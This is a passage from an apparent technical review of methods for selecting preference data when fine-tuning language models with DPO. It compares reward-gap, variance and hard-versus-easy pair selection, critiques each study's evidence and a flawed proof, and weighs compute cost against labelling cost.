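Lin and colleagues tested the rule on Gemma-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B, with the tasks of summarizing Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions. In each round, the current policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model labelled 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs. The resulting policies generally earned higher rewards than those trained on random pairs. Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well on Gemma but worse than random choice on Llama-2, where it started well and then declined. Lin and colleagues suggest that large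 gaps in implicit reward expose mistakes early on, when that reward is inaccurate, but later occur mostly in pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

They also split one dataset by topic and fine-tuned a copy of Gemma-2B on each half. Of three sets of preference data, the one that worked best for one copy worked worst for the other, even though both copies had the same pretraining.

The evidence for their rule is limited because the same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the final policies, on only 100 prompts per task. In one setting, the rules' results had also converged by the last round, and Lin and colleagues expect smaller differences with larger models and noisier data. That agrees with part of Oh and colleagues' account.

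### Choosing prompts by the spread of their responses

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, choose prompts before training starts. They generate five responses to each prompt, use an existing reward model to predict the probability that each response beats each of the others, and calculate the variance of those probabilities. Larger reward gaps give higher variance. With two responses, a gap of 0.2 gives a variance of 0.0025 and a gap of 3 gives 0.2. The variance is across responses, not across plausible reward models, so this too is a point-estimate rule. It is similar to the quality-gap selection that worked for Melikidze and colleagues, but it selects prompts.

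Guo and colleagues trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on the half of the prompts with the highest variance. These models had higher win rates than models trained on a random half in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. The gains were at most 3.4 points, with standard errors of one to two points, so the consistency is more persuasive than any single result. The reward model that ranked the prompts also labelled the responses, so selecting prompts this way saved training time but no labels.

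In another test, training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback's prompts gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% for the full set. Guo and colleagues call the labels human, but UltraFeedback's ratings came from an AI model. More importantly, they didn't compare the top 10% with a random 10%. DPO may have gained most of what it could from the first few thousand pairs, in which case random prompts would have done about as well.

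Their theory is also flawed. They claim that DPO's gradient on a prompt must be small if the variance, measured with the policy's implicit reward, is small. If this were true, DPO could never begin to learn, because that variance is zero for every prompt at the start of training. The proof wrongly treats the preferred and rejected responses as two ordinary samples from the policy, which ignores the labeller's choice.

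### Hard pairs and easy pairs

Studies that select pairs after labelling disagree about whether to favour pairs with a large reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap and report better results than with five other selection methods. The gap is negative when the scoring model scores the rejected response higher, so those pairs are selected first. These are the confident mistakes that Muldrew and colleagues hoped to find, but this method needs the labels to identify them.

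Some apparent mistakes are actually labelling errors. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that dropping difficult examples improved DPO on four models and two datasets, with a larger effect on the dataset known to contain labelling errors. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues removed these errors by assuming a perfect reward model. Easy pairs, those with large reward gaps, still worked better than hard ones, and training on the easiest 20% often worked as well as training on the full dataset. Labelling errors therefore can't fully explain why hard pairs do badly.

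### Computing time against labels

Oh and colleagues found that one round of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 9 seconds with random choice and 181 seconds with APL, which generates more candidates and scores them. Whether the extra time is worth the money depends on who labels the pairs. If a graphics processor costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents. For a batch of 64 human judgements at $1 each, APL would recover that cost by saving 0.3% of the labels. With an AI judge at one cent per label, it would have to save 30%.

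Lin and colleagues make the same argument for their rule, which needs even more computation per pair because it calculates gradients. Muldrew and colleagues also assumed that labels cost more than computing, and after every batch they retrained the policy from its starting point on all the labels. The twentyfold slowdown is therefore a weak objection where people do the labelling. The stronger objection to APL is that the extra computing did not improve the results in most of Oh and colleagues' comparisons.
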